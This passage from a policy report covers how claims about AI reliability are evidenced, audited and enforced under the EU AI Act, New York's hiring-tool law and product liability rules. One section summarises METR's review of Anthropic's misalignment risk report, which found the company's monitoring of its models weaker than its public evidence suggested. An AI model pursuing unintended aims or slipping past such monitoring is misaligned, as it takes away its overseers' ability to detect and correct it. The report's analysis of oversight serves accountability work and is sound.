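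Suppose the vendor wants to notice if accuracy falls from 94% to 90%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it happens. The number of cases it needs is:

n = (1.645√(0.94 × 0.06) + 0.842√(0.90 × 0.10))² ÷ (0.94 − 0.90)²

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard normal values for a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. The required sample is about 260 applications, in which the vendor would expect about 16 errors at 94% accuracy and 26 at 90%.

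This calculation treats the original 94% as exact, but that figure is an estimate from 1,000 CVs. Comparing the two samples directly would require about 380 new cases, and more if many came from the same employers. Any single check would also have a one-in-five chance of missing a fall of this size. If the vendor tested every month, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if nothing had changed. A reasonable rule would be to warn customers after the first alarm, test a second sample immediately, and withdraw the claim if that sample also shows a fall.

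Field data should include how much a system was used, as well as the problems reported. Consumer Reports has argued that crash counts for driverless cars mean little without the number of miles driven. Twelve complaints about a hiring tool would be worrying if it had screened 500 people, but would mean almost nothing if it had screened a million and most of them never learned that a tool was involved.

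Some events should end the claim without statistical evidence. Switching to another release of the language model should suspend the 91% claim until the vendor has repeated the test. The claim stops covering an employer as soon as it starts using the tool for nurses. The expiry date matters too, because the vendor must act to keep advertising the figure. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 comes close to this by requiring providers to define in advance what counts as a breach of their quality objectives, but it does not make a published accuracy figure expire.

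### What the extra evidence would cost

Labels are the main expense. At €5 per CV, the rate assumed earlier for the technical file, labeling the 1,000 test CVs costs €5,000. Checking 260 applications every three months costs €5,200 a year, and having a second panel review the 60 errors and 60 other CVs adds €600. The first-year total is €10,800, between a quarter and a half of the European Commission's estimate for all the extra compliance work on a high-risk system. The vendor would have to spend part of this anyway, because it already has to test and monitor its tool.

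The parts that the law does not specify are mostly quick or inexpensive to produce. A confidence interval takes minutes to calculate. Running 1,000 CVs through the language model eight times takes 8,000 requests, which would cost €80 at an assumed €0.01 each. Writing an expiry date costs nothing, but keeping an old model release available may be expensive, or impossible if the model company has already withdrawn it.

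A vendor could spend less on labelling by having another language model grade the answers. NAAIMES notes that such automated grading makes large evaluations practical. The recruiters should still label a random subset of perhaps 200 CVs, and the record should include how often the grader agreed with their labels. If the grader and the tool use the same language model, they may make the same mistakes, which would make the tool's score too high.

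Not every system needs the full record. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with a system's autonomy, since a person who reviews the output can catch some errors. A tool that suggests interview questions might need only a clear claim, a small test and a version number. All eleven parts are needed for a tool that rejects people before anyone reads their CVs, or for one whose reviewer spends only three seconds checking its output, like Recruiter 14.

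## Who checks the evidence and what follows if it fails

The CV vendor could compile all eleven parts of a reliability record and sell its tool across the EU without anyone outside the company reading the record. Article 43 of the AI Act lets the vendor do its own conformity assessment, as it does for almost all Annex III systems. Outsiders usually read the record only after a complaint, an incident or a lawsuit.

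### Self-assessment and notified bodies

Annex VI of the Act sets out the self-assessment. The vendor verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical file to judge whether the tool meets the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring match the file. It then signs the declaration of conformity. The people who carry out the assessment don't have to be independent of the people who built the tool, and in a company with 20 staff they may be the same people.

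A provider of remote face recognition can assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. The Commission has so far cited only the quality management standard, so if the others are still missing in December 2027, these providers will not be able to assess their own systems.

Under Annex VII, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical file, and can get full access to the training and test data. If the notified body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it runs its own. It may examine the trained model only when other reasonable methods have proved insufficient. For the CV tool, a notified body could collect and label new CVs and test the tool on them, which might reveal that the vendor had tested on easy ones.

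AI in products such as medical devices follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law. Under the July amendment, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, the high-risk label alone does not make an outside assessment compulsory for these products. Where product law lets manufacturers assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

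Outside assessment can fail too. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced inspections or examine the devices. A notified body that only read the CV vendor's documents could also miss an invented test result.

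It is unclear how many notified bodies EU states had designated under the AI Act by early December 2026, but preparations were slow. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some states were late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies. Notified bodies already working under product law have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act, only about six months before the duties for AI in products begin, so manufacturers could face a queue.

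### What authorities can demand

The most likely outside reader of the vendor's file is a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale.

| Reader | What they can obtain | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | The technical file, training and test data, and logs that the provider controls | The authority needs them for its work |
| Market surveillance authority | Source code | It is necessary for judging compliance, and other checks have been exhausted or proved insufficient |
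| AI Office | The same evidence, with explanations from staff and help from outside experts | The AI Office supervises the system |
| Equality bodies and other protectors of fundamental rights | Documents that the market surveillance authority holds or can request | They need them for their legal mandate |
| Rejected applicant | The employer's explanation of the tool's role in the decision | The decision significantly affects the applicant |

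Source code would not help much in checking the CV tool, because the vendor's code may do little more than send each CV to the language model and read the answer.

Authorities would learn more by testing a system than by reading the vendor's documents. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance lets them acquire products under a cover identity and examine them. For example, an authority could buy a licence for CV-screening software as an invented employer, submit the same 500 CVs twice and count how many answers changed.

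A national authority supervises the CV vendor, but if the model company launched its own hiring tool, the AI Office would supervise that tool. A company may ignore a simple request for information from the AI Office but can be fined for a misleading reply. If the AI Office requests the information by formal decision, the company has to provide it.

A company that still refuses faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with €10 billion in annual turnover, that is up to about €1.4 million a day. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on violations, including the company's name and any penalty, so buyers would learn about failures even though they cannot see the confidential file.

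The AI Office can penalise a violation for up to five years after it occurs, or after it ends if it was continuing. The second half of the file's ten-year storage period may therefore be more useful to researchers, courts and other authorities than to the AI Office.

### Fines and withdrawal

Article 99 of the AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of a provider's main duties. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The limit is whichever figure is higher for large companies, and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies and, since the July amendment, small mid-caps.

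If the CV vendor has an annual turnover of €4 million, it can be fined at most €120,000 for a breach and €40,000 for misleading an authority. Its testing and labelling cost about €10,800 in the first year, so skipping that work would cost more on average than doing it if the vendor had a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine for a breach. The risk may be much smaller, because authorities rarely impose the maximum and may never inspect a small vendor.

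Losing the right to sell would hurt the vendor more. An authority can order a provider to correct a system, withdraw it from sale or recall it, and can restrict sales if the provider does not fix the problem. A missing technical file is itself a breach that the provider must fix. A six-month ban could cost a company with one product €2 million in sales.

Article 99 also requires authorities to consider whether the company reported the violation itself and how well it cooperated. This gives a company that finds a fault some reason to disclose it, but the Act does not guarantee a particular reduction in the fine.

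### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City has required outside checks on hiring tools for longer than any other jurisdiction. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires an employer that uses certain automated tools to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify applicants.

The audit compares selection rates between groups. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city does not require employers to reach 0.8. A tool that chose applicants at random would usually score well on this measure.

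For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators spent several months looking for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). These results do not establish how many of the others had broken the law. An employer might not use a tool that the law covers, might have posted the audit where the investigators could not find it, or might have decided that its tool was outside the law's scope.

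Employers have a lot of room to decide whether the law covers their tool. It does if, for example, the tool's score counts for more than any other factor. If two employers used the same CV tool, and one said the score was the main factor while the other said it was one of several equal factors, only the first would need an audit.

The EU is stricter about this. A provider can argue that an Annex III system poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people, such as the CV tool, do not qualify for this exception.

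For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching for New York audits up to November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. The city keeps no central collection, and some employers or auditors overwrote old reports by posting new ones at the same web address. A person rejected in 2023 might therefore find only the 2024 audit.

Most of the audits reported ratios of at least 0.8, but many were missing information about applicants' sex or race. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9 between the women's rate and the men's. Another 100 applicants do not state their sex, and the tool advances 40 of them. If those 40 were 30 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women, the true ratio would be 0.69. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could hide ratios below 0.8 in many audits. They also criticised audits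 that used test data instead of real hiring records.

Published audits may also look better than unpublished ones. Wright and colleagues point out that an employer with a bad result could decide that posting it would be riskier than breaking the law. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more.

### How well the city enforced its law

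The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks.

*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology company's blog post, gives secondhand figures on the law's enforcement. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found 17. The city received only two complaints in two years. The auditors made 12 test calls to report a problem, and only three were directed to the right place.

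Two complaints are weak evidence that employers were obeying the law, because applicants can hardly complain about a tool nobody told them about. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), applicants often do not know that employers are using AI to screen them, and the city had trouble spotting violations when employers had disclosed nothing.

The city agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. EU authorities will start with stronger powers, since they can demand documents without waiting for a complaint. Their use of these powers will depend partly on staffing, and an authority with only two people to cover every AI system in the country would probably also end up waiting for complaints.

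### What METR saw and the public did not

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models and kept a fuller version private. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on misalignment, which roughly means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

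Examples that appeared only in the private version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A public reader could therefore have reached the right conclusion about the July models for the wrong reason. The mistake would matter for the next models, because limited capabilities offer less protection as models improve.

METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so METR was like an inspector who reads a technical file without testing the system. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions before publication.

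METR had much more access for its next investigation, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

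In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Readers cannot fully check that judgement, although METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing information. Any auditor of a confidential file could do the same. For instance, a notified body could say that its conclusion about a face recognition system rested mainly on tests it was not allowed to publish.

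Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the arrangement raised questions about independent oversight. A reviewer who needs the company's permission to return next year may hesitate to publish a harsh finding. But a reviewer with access only to public information would not have found the weakness in Anthropic's monitoring.

### Illinois's audits from 2028

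Illinois will become the first US state to require outside reviews of large frontier developers, through the yearly audits mandated by SB 315.

The rigor of an audit will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. New York City requires auditors to have no financial stake in the employer or the audit's outcome, but the employer still hires them. An auditor with a reputation for finding problems may get less work. If frontier developers choose their own auditors, they too will be tempted to choose lenient ones.

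In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge the investigators too. Publication would make an overly friendly review easier to spot, but it helps less when the company redacts the best evidence, as Anthropic did in November. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

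Access was already a problem in New York, where neither the employer nor its auditor can normally examine the vendor's model or training data directly. A frontier developer has direct access to its own model and training data, so an Illinois auditor should be able to learn more, as long as the company cannot limit the audit to documents it has selected.

The hardest problem may be deciding what standard to audit against. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, found that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules do provide a formula for the impact ratio. By contrast, Cotra argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk.

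An auditor could confirm that a developer followed its own published framework without knowing whether the framework was any good. Cotra would therefore put investigation before verification. Outside reviewers would form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and look for evidence. The CV vendor's claim of at least 91% agreement with recruiters is far easier to audit than a framework, because anyone with access to the tool, suitable CVs and three recruiters can test it.

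### When a court orders disclosure

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including software and AI. The injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

Suppose a hospital's AI software misses a collapsed lung and the patient is seriously injured. The patient must first present enough facts and evidence, such as the scan and a doctor's opinion, to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as test reports and logs. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.

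The court must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, or if the patient shows that the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so a company that supplied the underlying model might have to disclose its records too.

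The directive will rarely help someone whom the CV tool wrongly rejects. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not discrimination in itself or lost wages from a job the person never got. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems in more kinds of cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

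A rejected applicant would have to rely on discrimination law. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that an applicant who suspected discrimination had no right under EU law to learn whom the employer had hired. But a court could treat the employer's refusal to give any information as one factor pointing to discrimination. An applicant could also complain to a national equality body, which can obtain the vendor's file through the market surveillance authority. This is probably the applicant's best way to have the test results examined.

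### Better records or fewer candid ones?

The manufacturer of the X-ray software has a good reason to keep its formal records because it may have to disclose them. A signed report showing that the software found 92 of 100 collapsed lungs may help the manufacturer's defence, and losing that report could look like withholding it.

An engineer might write in an email, "I think we miss too many cases in people over 80. We should test this." A patient's lawyer would want that email as evidence, so a cautious manager might tell staff to raise such concerns by telephone, or might decide not to run the test. Wright and colleagues call this "deliberate ignorance" and argue that New York's law gives employers a strong incentive for it. The danger is plausible, but they could not show how many employers had acted on that incentive.

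The presumption for withheld evidence does not help when a company never ran a test, because the company has no results to disclose. The presumption for breaking mandatory safety rules partly fills this gap. Annex IV of the AI Act requires accuracy figures for the particular groups on whom a system is meant to be used. Once the high-risk duties for medical devices begin in August 2028, a manufacturer that never measured accuracy for older patients may have broken a mandatory safety rule, and the patient could use that breach as evidence of a defect. But the Act does not specify how many times to run each scan, so this presumption probably would not apply to a manufacturer that ran its test only once.

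Ignorance is also a limited defence in the EU. The directive generally lets a manufacturer escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. A company that avoided an ordinary test would still be liable for a defect the test would have found, and would have lost the chance to fix it before anyone was hurt. Colorado's duty to disclose "known" limitations, by contrast, gives companies a reason to avoid testing.

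The directive should therefore improve the records the law specifically requires, but staff may become more guarded in the ones they write voluntarily. That would be a loss, because the best explanation of a failure often starts as an engineer's guess.

US courts hearing damages claims over a plane crash may not admit the National Transportation Safety Board's findings on its cause, but they may admit the investigators' factual reports. An AI law could similarly let courts admit logs and raw test results while protecting a company's internal analysis of what went wrong. Companies would then have a reason to label as much as possible "analysis", so the law would have to list the records that always count as facts.
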